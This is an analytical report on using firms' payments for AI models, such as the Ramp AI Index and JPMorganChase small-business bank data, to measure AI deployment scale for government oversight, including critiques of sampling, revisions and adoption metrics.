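# Firms' payments for AI models as a measure of deployment scale

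## What payment records show and what AI overseers need to know

Many firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it from an outside supplier. The supplier may be a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells access to models it has developed, or a reseller, such as a cloud platform that sells access to another company's model. Each purchase leaves a payment record, which shows that one party paid another a given sum on a given date by card, bank transfer or invoice. Economists use these records to measure how AI spreads through the economy. Regulators could also use them to track deployment scale, which means how many organisations use AI systems, how heavily, and for what share of their work. Whether the records are good enough for that depends largely on what they contain.

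A software company can use Anthropic's Claude models through the API, which lets its software send requests to a model. Providers normally bill API use by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A company with a usage contract gets one invoice at the end of each calendar month. Anthropic's *Understanding your Claude API invoices* lists what the invoice contains, including a total covering API calls, test chats and other services on the account; the customer's name, address and tax details; any balance carried over from earlier bills; and the amount due. Anyone who sees the invoice learns who paid whom, when and how much. The line items, which are the separate products or services on the bill, sometimes add more.

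Payment records can identify the model if the seller names it on the bill, but they do not show what the company used it for, how autonomously it acted, or whether any harm followed. The same total could cover marketing copy or the screening of job applicants, and either answers that an employee read and corrected or long runs in which a software agent acted alone.

The date of a payment may not show when a firm used the models. Most organisations buy API credits in advance, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, and the credits expire after a year without a refund. A firm that buys $12,000 of credits in January may use them all by March, spread them over the year or let half of them expire, and the payment record is the same in each case. Automatic top-ups track use more closely. If a firm sets its balance to refill to $1,200 whenever it falls to $200, each purchase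 is for about $1,000 and follows about $1,000 of use, so the time between purchases shows fairly well how fast the firm is using credits.

Seat subscriptions further weaken the link between payments and use, because they charge a fixed fee per user, however much that person uses the model. Anthropic's *Understanding your Pro or Max plan invoices* notes that a subscription renews until the customer cancels it, so customers can keep paying after they lose interest. Anthropic's *Understanding your Team plan invoices* explains that extra usage credits come with separate receipts, so one customer can generate both a flat monthly fee and irregular purchases. Some API use never appears as an API payment, because several of Anthropic's subscription plans include a monthly allowance of API credits.

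### Identifying the seller and the product

The three payment methods differ in how much they disclose. A card payment carries a short description of the seller. Visa's merchant data manual (Visa, 2025) allots 25 characters to the seller's name and requires the name that cardholders will recognise. An online marketplace may enter its own name and leave out the actual seller. If a payment facilitator (a company that takes card payments on behalf of other sellers) handles the payment, the field may hold the seller's name alone or both names joined by an asterisk. When a firm buys an AI tool through a marketplace, its card statement may therefore not name any AI company.

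Even when a payment record clearly names the seller, it does not show how widely the firm deploys AI. A charge from a model provider could pay for one employee's subscription, forty seats, or API credits behind a product with a million users. Payments to smaller sellers are harder to recognize as AI spending, because an analyst must already know that an unfamiliar start-up sells AI.

Card networks also give each seller a merchant category code. According to Float's *MCC Mapping for Merchant Category Controls*, a help page from a company that issues business cards, the network assigns the code when a merchant first starts accepting cards, usually by industry, and more than 800 codes are in use. The code therefore describes the seller's trade and gives little information about the item sold. A cloud company may well have the same code for storage, databases and access to language models, and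 an office software company that added an AI assistant last year had no obvious reason to change its code.

Bank transfer records are even less detailed, giving only the two account holders, a date, a sum and perhaps a reference typed by the payer. Invoices are the most detailed of the three because the seller itemises them. A transfer can sometimes be matched to its invoice by amount. Anthropic, for example, requires the two to agree to the cent. A few private companies see all three kinds of record. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment and publishes the Ramp AI Index, ties every transaction to an itemised receipt or bill.

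### Breadth, intensity, dependence and capability

Deployment scale has several dimensions, which can change independently. One is breadth, the number of organisations that use AI and their spread across sectors and regions. Payment data measure breadth better than they measure the other dimensions, because counting payers requires little more than a list of AI sellers and a rule for which payments count. The result is paid adoption, the share of firms with a recorded AI payment that meets a stated rule on amount and period.

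Intensity is how heavily each organisation uses AI. The closest measure in the accounts is spending intensity, or AI spending per employee per month. A firm of 40 people with a $2,000 monthly bill has a spending intensity of $50. An overseer would want to distinguish an economy in which every firm pays for two seats from one in which a tenth of firms run agents around the clock, though total spending could be similar in both.

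Dependence on a model provider is how much of a firm's or a sector's work would stop if that provider failed, raised prices or withdrew a model. Payments show how spending divides among providers, but not how hard it would be to switch. A firm that sends all its money to one provider may be able to switch in an afternoon, while a firm that splits its spending evenly between two may have built its most important product around one of them.

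Capability in use is what the deployed systems can do, including whether they have tools such as a web browser and how long they act without a person checking. This dimension matters most for severe risks, and it is the one that payment records measure least well.

### From payment to risk

Three inferences separate a payment from a risk, and each has its own assumptions.

Inferring use from payment assumes that the firm used what it bought at about the time it paid, and that the use was its own. A software company's API bill may mostly reflect its customers' requests, in which case the activity belongs to other firms and perhaps to other industries.

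Inferring capability from use requires knowing something about which model the firm ran. At $1 per million tokens, $1,000 buys a billion tokens, while at $25 it buys 40 million. A large bill can therefore reflect a lot of routine text from a small model or a modest amount of work by the strongest one available. The surrounding software also matters, because tools can extend what a model does in ways that are hard to foresee.

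Inferring risk from capability is the largest step, because it requires assumptions about the task, the safeguards and the people affected, and the bill records none of these. A recruiter that screens thousands of applicants with a cheap model may spend less than a design studio and affect many more people's lives.

How much this matters depends on how an analyst uses the series. Estimating the level of deployment requires each assumption to be roughly true, but estimating its growth only requires the errors to stay constant. If a fifth of paid seats sit idle in both of two years, for example, the growth rate is still correct. Growth estimates can be wrong when companies change how they sell AI. If a provider moves API credits into a subscription plan, recorded API spending can fall while API use stays the same.

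### Why governments want information after release

Governments first learned about AI systems mainly through tests before release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that these tests cannot fully predict what happens later, because risk arises from how systems are used and how they interact with people and institutions. It gives the example of medicines, where the US Food and Drug Administration monitors effects across the population after approval and can add a warning label or remove a product from the market. Governments know much less about AI. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) reports that in most cases they do not know whether courts or utility companies in their own countries use it.

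*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that both the generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now call for post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting information on the use and effects of AI systems after release. The duty falls mainly on the companies that develop, provide or deploy AI, which use their own operational data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that effective monitoring also needs outside inputs, from users, auditors, researchers and bodies that track incidents. Payment records could be one such input, because banks and card networks hold their own copies regardless of what AI companies publish.

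Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort post-deployment information into three classes. Model integration and usage information covers who uses AI: how models reach the market, which companies build applications on them and which industries adopt them. Application usage information covers how people use AI in a given setting, and comes from activity logs, user feedback and field tests. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect the three classes so that they can compare a rise in use with a rise in harm.

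Payments belong in the first class. The left-hand column below lists data points that Stein and colleagues suggest governments could request. Their paper does not match these data points to payments, so the right-hand column is this report's inference from what a bill contains.

| Data point | What payments could contribute |
|---|---|
| Size of user base and total volume of model use | A count of paying firms, and a rough stand-in for volume |
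| Use by sector | Spending by industry, if the payer's industry is known |
| Use by location | Spending by billing address, which may be a head office |
| Hours when a model is unavailable | Nothing |
| Intended use, such as CV screening | Nothing, unless the seller offers only one kind of tool |
| Degree of tool use | Nothing, unless a line item names the tool |
| Anonymised chat logs | Nothing |
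| Misuse statistics | Nothing |
| Incident reports | A denominator: incidents per paying firm |

The number of firms paying for AI may be more useful than it looks, because it can serve as the denominator of an incident rate. Ten reported failures in hospitals imply a much higher rate if twenty hospitals pay for AI than if two thousand do. Analysts need the payer's name to make this comparison, because it lets them link a payment to the firm's industry, its headcount and any incident report that names the firm.

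The 2024 proposals also mention payment data, but for a different purpose. Stein and Dunlop note that credit card providers give anonymised data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which publishes them for economic monitoring and research. They cite this as evidence that companies can routinely share sensitive information with government. The later paper with Bernardi presents the same arrangement as a possible model for regular reports on AI integration and use. Neither work proposes that governments track firms' payments to AI companies, and the British precedent supports only the claim that such tracking would be practical.

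### Ecosystem monitoring and five oversight tasks

Tracking firms' payments for AI is part of a broader kind of work called ecosystem monitoring. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) uses the term for gathering and providing information on who takes part in AI development and use, how they relate to one another, where trends are heading and what effects may follow. The paper lists usage patterns of AI in different industries among the trends that researchers could still quantify, and payment data are directly relevant to those patterns.

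People have inferred hidden facts from financial data before. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) use this example in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* to introduce their own indirect signal. They ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The share flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to an average of 7% across the Chinese sources and 5% across the American ones by 2026. Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing.

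They argue that procurement disclosures capture formal adoption better than day-to-day use. That criticism applies to seat subscriptions more than to metered API bills, which rise only when someone sends requests. They also say that a change in their own signal would not justify strong conclusions but could help investigators decide where to look more closely. A payment series could plausibly do the same.

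*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists the gap between collecting usage data and learning anything useful about impacts as one of the main difficulties of usage monitoring. Payment records are even less direct evidence of impacts than usage data. The agenda also warns that adversarial actors can evade most methods of ecosystem monitoring. A firm could keep payments out of its records, for example, by having an employee use a personal card.

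Overseers might still want a payment series for at least five tasks, and it will not serve them equally well:

- **Tracking spread by sector** means following the share of firms in each industry that pay for AI, so that regulators of hospitals, banks or schools know when it has become common among the organisations they supervise.
- **Spotting dependence on one supplier** means finding sectors in which most AI spending goes to a single model provider, whose failure would reach many firms at once.
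- **Noticing surges in heavy use** means detecting when a group of firms begins to spend far more than before, which may be an early sign that agents have taken over work that people used to do.
- **Measuring the response to an event** means comparing payments before and after a model release, a serious incident, a price change or a new rule.
- **Checking a named firm** means finding out whether a particular company buys a particular kind of AI, for instance because it has told its regulator that it does not.

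## Business card and invoice payments: the Ramp AI Index

The Ramp AI Index is a monthly estimate of how many American businesses pay for AI and how much they spend on it. Ramp compiles it from the card and bill payments it handles for its clients. The index drew on over 30,000 client firms when it began in spring 2025 (Ramp, 2025) and now covers more than 85,000 (Ramp, 2026).

### From a receipt to an adoption rate

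After a purchase, the client uploads the receipt or bill, and Ramp's software extracts the text of each line item. Ramp uses the merchant's name and the line items to decide whether the purchase was an AI product or service. The line items matter most when the seller also sells other things, as cloud companies do. Ramp counts card payments, invoices and ACH transfers (payments between US bank accounts).

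A firm is an adopter in any month when it pays any amount for an AI product or service. A manufacturer with 3,000 staff, one of whom expenses a $20 chatbot subscription, counts the same as a software company with a $2 million API bill. Paid adoption is the share of businesses in the sample that are adopters.

The index can miss paying firms because it counts payments month by month. Ramp does not mention in its method notes spreading an annual payment over the months it covers, and under the rule as written, a firm that buys a year's subscription in January counts as an adopter only in January. If 60% of firms had a paid AI product and a tenth of those paid once a year, on dates spread evenly over the year, the index would show 54.5%.

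Ramp's models also predict each firm's sector, following the standard North American industry classification (NAICS), and its size class, using internal and outside data on revenue and headcount. A start-up that sells scheduling software to clinics could be classified under information or healthcare, and the difference would matter to a regulator of clinics. The method notes include no error rates for the text extraction, the AI classification or the sector labels.

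Ramp measures spending intensity by dividing a firm's monthly AI spending by a headcount from company data. An outdated headcount distorts the result. If a start-up has grown from five people to ten but its record still shows five, its spending per employee will appear to be twice the true figure.

### Adoption by vendor, sector and size

As of 5 December 2026, Ramp's latest monthly release was the one from 11 November, which covers October. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes most of the company's commentary on the index. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) put overall paid adoption in October at 56.8%, up one percentage point from September. That month, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceXAI's share rose by 2.2 points from September.

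The dashboard's breakdown by sector and size runs to September:

| Group | Paid adoption, September 2026 | Change from August, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 55.9% | +0.6 |
| Information | 79.9% | -0.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | +0.6 |
| Manufacturing | 60.9% | +0.6 |
| Retail trade | 49.9% | +1.6 |
| Construction | 43.2% | +1.9 |
| Healthcare | 42.5% | +0.2 |
| Accommodation and food | 33.0% | +0.4 |
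| Large businesses | 65.7% | +0.5 |
| Medium-sized businesses | 62.5% | +1.1 |
| Small businesses | 50.0% | +0.5 |

The share of firms paying for AI varies much more by sector than by firm size. The information sector, which includes software and publishing, is 47 points ahead of accommodation and food, while large businesses are 16 points ahead of small ones. In September, the share grew fastest in construction and retail and barely changed in the information sector. The sector breakdown is the most useful part of the index for an overseer who wants to know when AI has become common in a particular industry, although a category can be broad. "Healthcare", for example, includes both hospital groups and small dental practices.

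A firm can pay several vendors, so the vendor percentages are not market shares. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Together with the April adoption rates as Ramp first published them, this implies that about 44% of all businesses in the sample paid at least one of the two, and about 23% paid both. Overall adoption was 50.6%, so only about 7% of businesses paid for AI without paying either company. The dashboard's vendor adoption figures have no row for Google. The Information reported that Google includes its Gemini chatbot in its Workspace office software, so firms can use Gemini without a separate AI payment.

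Ramp also tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which give firms access to hundreds of models, including ones with open weights (model files that anyone can download and run). Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-paying businesses used such a platform in June, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share at 6.4% by August. Ramp treats these payments as an imperfect proxy for the use of open and Chinese models, since the platforms sell closed models too. In June, the platforms' customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all AI-paying businesses, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Platform payments therefore seem to identify firms that use open models in addition to the leading American ones, and few that have switched away.

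### Spending per employee

In June 2026 Ramp began publishing spending per employee alongside paid adoption. Kharazian reported October figures of $16.32 per employee a month for the median paying firm, $801 for the top 10% and about $10,200 for the top 1%.

The figure for each top group is that group's median, so the top 10% figure is what a firm at the 95th percentile of payers spends, and the top 1% figure is what a firm at the 99.5th percentile spends. Ramp excludes the 43% of firms in the sample that pay nothing. Including them would lower the overall median to well below $16.

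A typical paying firm with 40 employees thus spends about $650 a month, which could cover a $20 subscription for most of the staff or a few expensive seats for its programmers. At the other extreme, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the top 1% spent $7,449 per employee in May, less than half of a typical engineer's monthly salary. That analysis used a fairly narrow list of vendors, essentially the main providers of language models, AI infrastructure companies and some specialised AI sellers. It therefore excluded spending on ordinary software with AI features.

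### How a few hundred firms account for most of the money

Kharazian reported in November that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* cited Ramp's data for a slightly different claim, that the top 1% of *customers* generate 80% of enterprise revenue at each company.

The number of firms involved depends on the wording. One per cent of a sample of 85,000 businesses is 850 firms. One per cent of those that pay for AI is about 480, and one per cent of each provider's own customers is about 380 for Anthropic and 345 for OpenAI. All of these groups are small, so the main point holds for each. The 80% is a share of revenue from Ramp's clients only. OpenAI and Anthropic also have customers outside that sample, so the true concentration could be higher or lower.

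Other figures in the PYMNTS article suggest that the full accounts are also very uneven. Two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion in revenue Anthropic reached in 2025. More than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion. Cursor and GitHub sell AI coding help to other companies, so those companies' programmers generate much of the usage that Cursor and GitHub pay for.

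Such concentration makes the number of paying firms a poor guide to volume. Suppose 10,000 firms pay $10 million a month in total, and the top 100 account for 80% of it. Each of the top 100 pays $80,000 on average, and each of the other 9,900 pays about $202. If 1,000 new firms start paying $202 a month, the number of payers rises by 10% but spending rises by only 2%. If the top 100 instead cut their bills by a quarter, spending falls by 20% and the number of payers stays the same.

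The October data contain a mild version of this. Anthropic's paid adoption rose by 1.1 points while spending on its tokens grew 0.5%. OpenAI's paid adoption was flat while spending on its tokens grew 2.1%. (The token figures come from a separate Ramp product with a smaller sample, so the comparison is loose.)

Ramp sometimes treats two groups of firms as a single "top 1%". Its spending figures rank firms by AI spending per employee, while its revenue claim ranks them by total AI spending. A two-person start-up with a $20,000 monthly bill spends $10,000 per employee, which puts it in the top 1% on the first ranking. A bank with 5,000 staff and a $500,000 monthly bill pays 25 times as much in total but only $100 per employee, so it is outside the top 10% on that ranking. The two groups probably overlap, since Kharazian describes the biggest spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology,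 finance and technical services. Ramp has not published how far they overlap.

Because spending is concentrated, an overseer could feasibly follow the few hundred firms that would account for most of the measured volume. But concentration also makes total spending a fragile indicator. The biggest spenders have similar investors and work in similar industries, so a bad year for venture capital could cut AI spending sharply even if nothing had changed in the other 99% of firms.

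### Departments and working hours

The November release introduced figures by department. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify, down from a peak in the summer. Customer success and support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian suggests that customer service chatbots may have caused the increase.

These figures are the index's closest measure of what firms use AI for, which an ordinary bill does not show. If the support figure holds up, it is an early sign that AI has spread from programmers to work that deals directly with the public. One reason to wait before relying on it is that Kharazian did not report what share of all spending Ramp can assign to a department, and a change in that share could move the percentages. The department that pays may also differ from the one that uses the system, as when engineers build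 a support chatbot and its API costs stay in their budget. And because so few firms supply most of the money, a handful of large companies that set up chatbots, or just moved an existing bill to another budget, could have produced much of the jump.

Ramp has also examined the timing of AI use for signs of agents working without people. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reasoned that round-the-clock agents would spread use evenly over the week, with about 14% of it on Sunday. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

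The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The pattern is evidence that most business AI doesn't yet run continuously, but it can't show how closely anyone supervises the rest. An agent that someone starts on Tuesday morning and leaves alone for six hours produces weekday tokens, and so does a support chatbot whose customers write in office hours. Sunday use may also have grown even though its share fell. If total use doubled over the period, Sunday use grew by nearly 30%.

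### The June 2026 revision

In May 2026 the index made news because Anthropic had apparently overtaken OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* put April adoption at 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. The March figures in Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* were 30.6% and 35.2%, so Anthropic gained 3.8 points in a month and OpenAI lost 2.9.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected in the Axios article *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* that the company's large projects "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp counted invoices as well as card payments, so the objection was incomplete, but it was still fair to ask whether the index missed large contracts.

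A month later Ramp changed its method, partly "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic". The June release gave new levels for May along with the change from April. Subtracting the change from the level gives a revised figure for April, which Ramp did not print:

| Vendor | April, as first published | May, in the June release | Reported change from April | Implied revised April |
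|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 41.0% | +2.5 points | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.5% | -0.1 points | 39.6% |

The printed levels and changes imply that, on the revised basis, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April and Anthropic overtook it in May. The gap is too large for rounding to explain. Ramp offers the full series for download, and its April values would show which company was ahead that month.

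The June release described Anthropic as "remaining the leader", which counts against the inference because it does not fit a lead that began that month. If Ramp calculated the monthly changes with the old method and the levels with the new one, Anthropic could have led in April under both methods. Later releases do not suggest that Ramp mixes methods in this way. The July release put Anthropic at 42.4% in June, up 1.4 points, which matches 41.0% for May. The wording more likely followed the previous month's headline.

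Whichever order is right, the implied April figure for OpenAI rose by 7.3 points, or nearly a quarter, and the one for Anthropic rose by 4.1 points. The larger correction for OpenAI is consistent with its complaint about missing contracts, although Ramp did not connect the two. The sample also changed. VentureBeat (2026) described it in May as more than 50,000 businesses, and in June Ramp referred to more than 70,000. Ramp did not separate the effect of the new firms from that of the new method.

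The revision also seems to have changed the history. VentureBeat, using Ramp's data before June, reported that OpenAI had peaked near 36.5% in mid-2025 and had declined slowly since. The revised May level of 39.5% is above that peak. An analyst who used the first version to study why businesses were leaving OpenAI in spring 2026 may have been trying to explain a decline that did not happen.

### Late payments and smaller revisions

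Ramp revises the index in ordinary months too, because some transactions reach its dataset late. Spending by the top 1% is the least stable figure. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the July value was about $7,400 per employee. A month later Ramp raised it to $7,976 and reported a 9.7% fall in August, to $7,205. Kharazian discussed possible causes of the fall, including engineers' summer holidays and lower prices. The dashboard now shows $8,568 for August. Unless Ramp has since raised the July figure as well, spending rose about 7% in August instead of falling.

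Ramp had warned that the figure was volatile and subject to change. The top 1% of paying firms includes fewer than 500 firms, and late bills can change both how much those firms spent and which firms are in the group.

Revisions to paid adoption are smaller, but so are the monthly changes. Ramp first put August adoption at 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI, and the dashboard now shows 43.5% and 39.5%. These revisions of about 0.3 points are about as large as the gain originally reported for Anthropic that month (0.34 points) and about three times as large as the one for OpenAI (0.09 points).

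This affects two of the oversight tasks above, noticing surges in heavy use and measuring the response to an event. A regulator that relied on the first August figure would have concluded that the heaviest users were cutting back. Waiting two or three months would help, and so would a public archive of each month's figures as first published.

### Who is in the sample

Every business in the index is a Ramp client. At the launch, Ramp called it "a fair criticism" that firms which choose an AI-oriented expense platform may also be more likely to buy AI. It replied that the index may still be too low because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. Both points are right, but the errors are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

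Ramp's overall adoption rate depends on its mix of clients, because adoption varies with how firms are funded. In March 2026, paid adoption was 80% among venture-backed companies, 64% among companies with private equity owners and 45% among the rest. Ramp found higher adoption among venture-backed firms in every industry it tracks, including construction, where their rate was 77%. The three funding-group rates average to the overall 50.4% only if firms with venture or private equity money make up roughly 15% to 28% of the sample. Few American businesses have either kind of investor, so the overall rate probably overstates adoption nationwide.

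Firm size has a similar effect. The September rates imply that small businesses make up between 53% and 62% of the sample. If they made up 95%, and each size class kept its current rate, overall adoption would be about 51% instead of 55.9%. In its method notes, Ramp does not mention weighting the sample to match the national mix of firms or give the cutoffs between size classes, so outsiders cannot properly correct for this.

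A changing sample can also create false growth, because the index does not track the same firms every month. If venture-backed companies grew from 10% to 15% of the sample and replaced firms from the 45% group, paid adoption would rise by 1.75 points without any firm changing its behaviour, which is more than the whole increase in October. Ramp's client base has grown very quickly, and a second series restricted to firms that were present throughout would show how much of the trend is real. Overall paid adoption rose by 12.1 points in the year to September, which is too much for sample changes alone to explain, but small monthly changes are much less certain.

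The sample leaves out government bodies, foreign companies and firms that use another expense system. It may also miss some of what Ramp's clients buy, because they don't have to pay every bill through Ramp. Large companies with several banks and purchasing departments seem the most likely to pay for AI outside Ramp.

### Ramp's commercial interest and the Federal Reserve's copy

Ramp benefits when companies worry about their AI spending, because it sells Token Spend Management, a product that imports clients' usage and billing data from AI providers. An index of rising AI bills advertises that product well. The index also brings Ramp attention. Ramp advertises its presence on the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service that many financial traders use, and counts executives from three of the top AI model companies among its newsletter's subscribers. Kharazian wrote Ramp's April 2026 letter, *What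 drives AI adoption?*, with colleagues at the investment firm Coatue. Since launching the index in spring 2025, Ramp has also argued that official statistics are too low, most directly in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, so it has a stake in the index being high.

There is little sign that these interests have shaped the results. Ramp published a series called "Cracks in the AI Thesis", which a company trying to promote AI would be unlikely to do, and it disclosed the corrections to its July figures itself. The more serious problem is that nobody outside Ramp can check the work, because Ramp publishes anonymised totals but keeps the receipts, the vendor list and the classification models private. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) linked payments to workforce records for more than 21,000 firms, which shows that Ramp can identify individual firms internally.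 An auditor with the same access could test a sample of receipts and report the error rate.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) announced on 19 October that FRED, the free economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, had added 14 series from the Ramp AI Index. They cover adoption overall and by provider, industry and company size, and anyone can now chart them next to official statistics on employment or output. The announcement describes the data as Ramp's own calculation and does not mention any independent check by the bank, so inclusion in FRED makes the index easier to use but not more accurate.

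It may also make the index easier to misread. The FRED Blog post reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, although the series are more carefully titled "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses". Ramp's own letters also generalize beyond Ramp's customers when they refer to the share of "U.S. businesses" that pay Anthropic. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an AI investor's comparison of adoption estimates, uses the better label "observed buying" and attributes the 55.9% to Ramp's transaction sample.

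The St. Louis Fed also runs ALFRED, an archive of economic data as they stood on earlier dates. If ALFRED stores successive versions of the Ramp series, researchers could measure future revisions directly. But the bank added the series months after the June revision, so the original April figures would have to come from Ramp or from someone who downloaded them at the time.

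## Bank account payments by small businesses

A large bank's records cover a more ordinary set of firms than Ramp's do, including sole traders with no use for expense software, but they show less about each purchase. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (April 2026), from JPMorganChase's research institute, covers 4.6 million small US firms that had Chase business deposit accounts between 2019 and 2025. It counts a firm as active if, in at least three of the previous 12 months, the firm made ten or more transactions and paid out at least $500. The study leaves out firms with more than three accounts or three locations.

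The institute identified more than 500 AI tools. A provider qualifies if AI is a core part of its product, or if it has made "substantial, identifiable investments in AI technologies". The institute counts all payments to a qualifying provider as AI payments. It aims to exclude AI features inside other software, but it classifies payments by provider, not by line item, so it is hard to see how it could exclude those features for a large software company that qualifies on the second criterion.

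The firms' purchases also shifted from mostly marketing software in the early years to generative AI, which had the largest share of payments in every industry by 2025. The last three years of the series therefore track the spread of general-purpose models better than the first four.

### Adopters and users

In the study, an adopter is a firm that has ever paid for an AI service, and a user is a firm that pays in a given period. A florist that bought one month of a chatbot subscription in 2023 and then cancelled is still an adopter in December 2025, but no longer a user.

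Adopters made up 1.7% of firms in 2019 and 5.2% around the start of 2023. The share then rose to 8.3% by the end of that year, 11.6% in 2024 and 17.7% in December 2025. Once a firm counts as an adopter, it always does, so the share would keep rising even if many firms tried AI and gave it up.

The ratio of consistent to sporadic users is better evidence on that point. A user is consistent if it paid for AI in at least half the months observed that year, or if its AI spending for the year was above the 90th percentile. The ratio was 1.5 to 1.6 in 2019–2021 (about 60% of users were consistent), fell to about 1.2 in 2022–2023 (about 55%) and reached nearly 1.8 in 2025 (about 64%).

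JPMorganChase attributes the dip to newcomers who tried generative AI after November 2022. That can explain little of the low figure for 2022, because only a month of the year remained. Part of the 2023 dip may come from the definition. A firm that subscribes in September pays in only four months of that year, so it usually counts as sporadic even if it never cancels. But the number of adopters grew by roughly half in both 2023 and 2025, so the same effect should have held the ratio down in 2025. The ratio rose anyway, so the recovery looks real.

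The share of generative AI users that pay every month also rose, from 4% to 30% by 2025. A firm counts as paying every month if it makes at least 12 payments in the year, so a firm with two monthly subscriptions qualifies after six months, and a firm with one that began in February does not qualify that year.

### Did newer firms adopt faster?

The study's main finding is that newer firms adopted AI much faster. Firms founded in 2025 reached 10% adoption in about six months, while those founded in 2019 took 77 months. Only 1.2% of the 2019 cohort had adopted AI when they started operating, compared with 6.5% of the 2025 cohort.

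The results look different when the months are converted into dates. The last column below gives this report's calculation of those dates, counted from January of the founding year.

| Year founded | Months to 10% adoption | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | June 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | March 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | April 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | February 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | December 2024 |
| 2024 | 15 | April 2025 |
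| 2025 | 6 | July 2025 |

All seven cohorts reached 10% within about seven months of one another. Counting from the middle of each founding year moves every date by six months but leaves the spread the same. The 2019 firms took 77 months mainly because ChatGPT was released almost four years after they were founded. The cohort figures are therefore mostly evidence that AI spread quickly among firms of every age in 2024 and 2025, and only weak evidence that young firms are more inclined to adopt it.

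Older firms may even have had higher adoption rates. Overall adoption was 11.6% at the end of 2024, when hardly any of the cohorts in the table had reached 10%. Firms founded before 2019 must therefore have been above the average, unless the study calculates its cohort rates on a different base, for example by including firms that have since closed.

### Employers and non-employers

Firms with employees adopted AI more often than firms without. Their adoption rate rose from 9.6% in January 2023 to 26.1% in December 2025, while the rate for firms without employees rose from 4% to 15.3%. JPMorganChase describes this as a widening gap. The gap nearly doubled in percentage points, from 5.6 to 10.8, although the ratio between the two rates fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

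Revenue does not explain why employers adopt AI more often than non-employers. Among firms with revenue under $250,000, 27.6% of employers had adopted AI, against 14.3% of non-employers. JPMorganChase suggests that employers have more people available to use the tools. A simpler explanation may be that a firm counts as an adopter if anyone there makes a single purchase. If each person had a 15% chance of having bought an AI tool on the firm's account, independently of colleagues, a two-person firm would have a 28% chance of being an adopter.

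JPMorganChase's *The AI adoption gap* (2026), a follow-up using the same bank data, looked at the gender and age of owners. According to Women in Academia Report's *The Gender Gap in AI Adoption for Small Business Owners* (2026), the follow-up found that adoption was 19.7% among male-owned firms and 17.2% among women-owned firms in 2025, up from roughly 2% and 1.7% in 2019. Here too, the gap grew in percentage points while the ratio between the two rates barely changed. An overseer checking whether a group is falling behind should look at both measures.

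### Why the median bill fell while AI spread

Median spending among small firms that paid for AI fell from about $80 a month in 2022 to about $30 in 2025. But the median rose among firms that had started paying earlier. For those that first paid in 2019, it rose from about $50 a month to about $90 by 2025, and for those that started in 2021, it rose by about half.

Both can be true because the group of paying firms changed. Suppose five firms pay for AI in 2022, and their monthly bills are $30, $60, $80, $120 and $300. The median is $80 and the total is $590. By 2025 each of the five pays 10% more, and eight new firms have joined on a $30 plan. There are now 13 bills, and the middle one is $30. The median has fallen by more than 60%, although no firm cut its spending and the total has risen by about half, to $889.

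The Chase data fit this account well. Firms that adopted in 2024 started at a median of $20 a month, about the price of one chatbot subscription. The share of users spending $40 a month or less rose from 38% in 2019 to 63% in 2025, while the share spending more than $150 fell from 22% to 16%. Since adopters became about ten times as common over those years, the number of firms spending more than $150 almost certainly grew several times over.

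The evidence that established users spent more is weaker if the calculation excludes firms that cancel. The median for the 2019 adopters could then rise just because the less interested firms left. The study does not specify how it treats firms that cancel.

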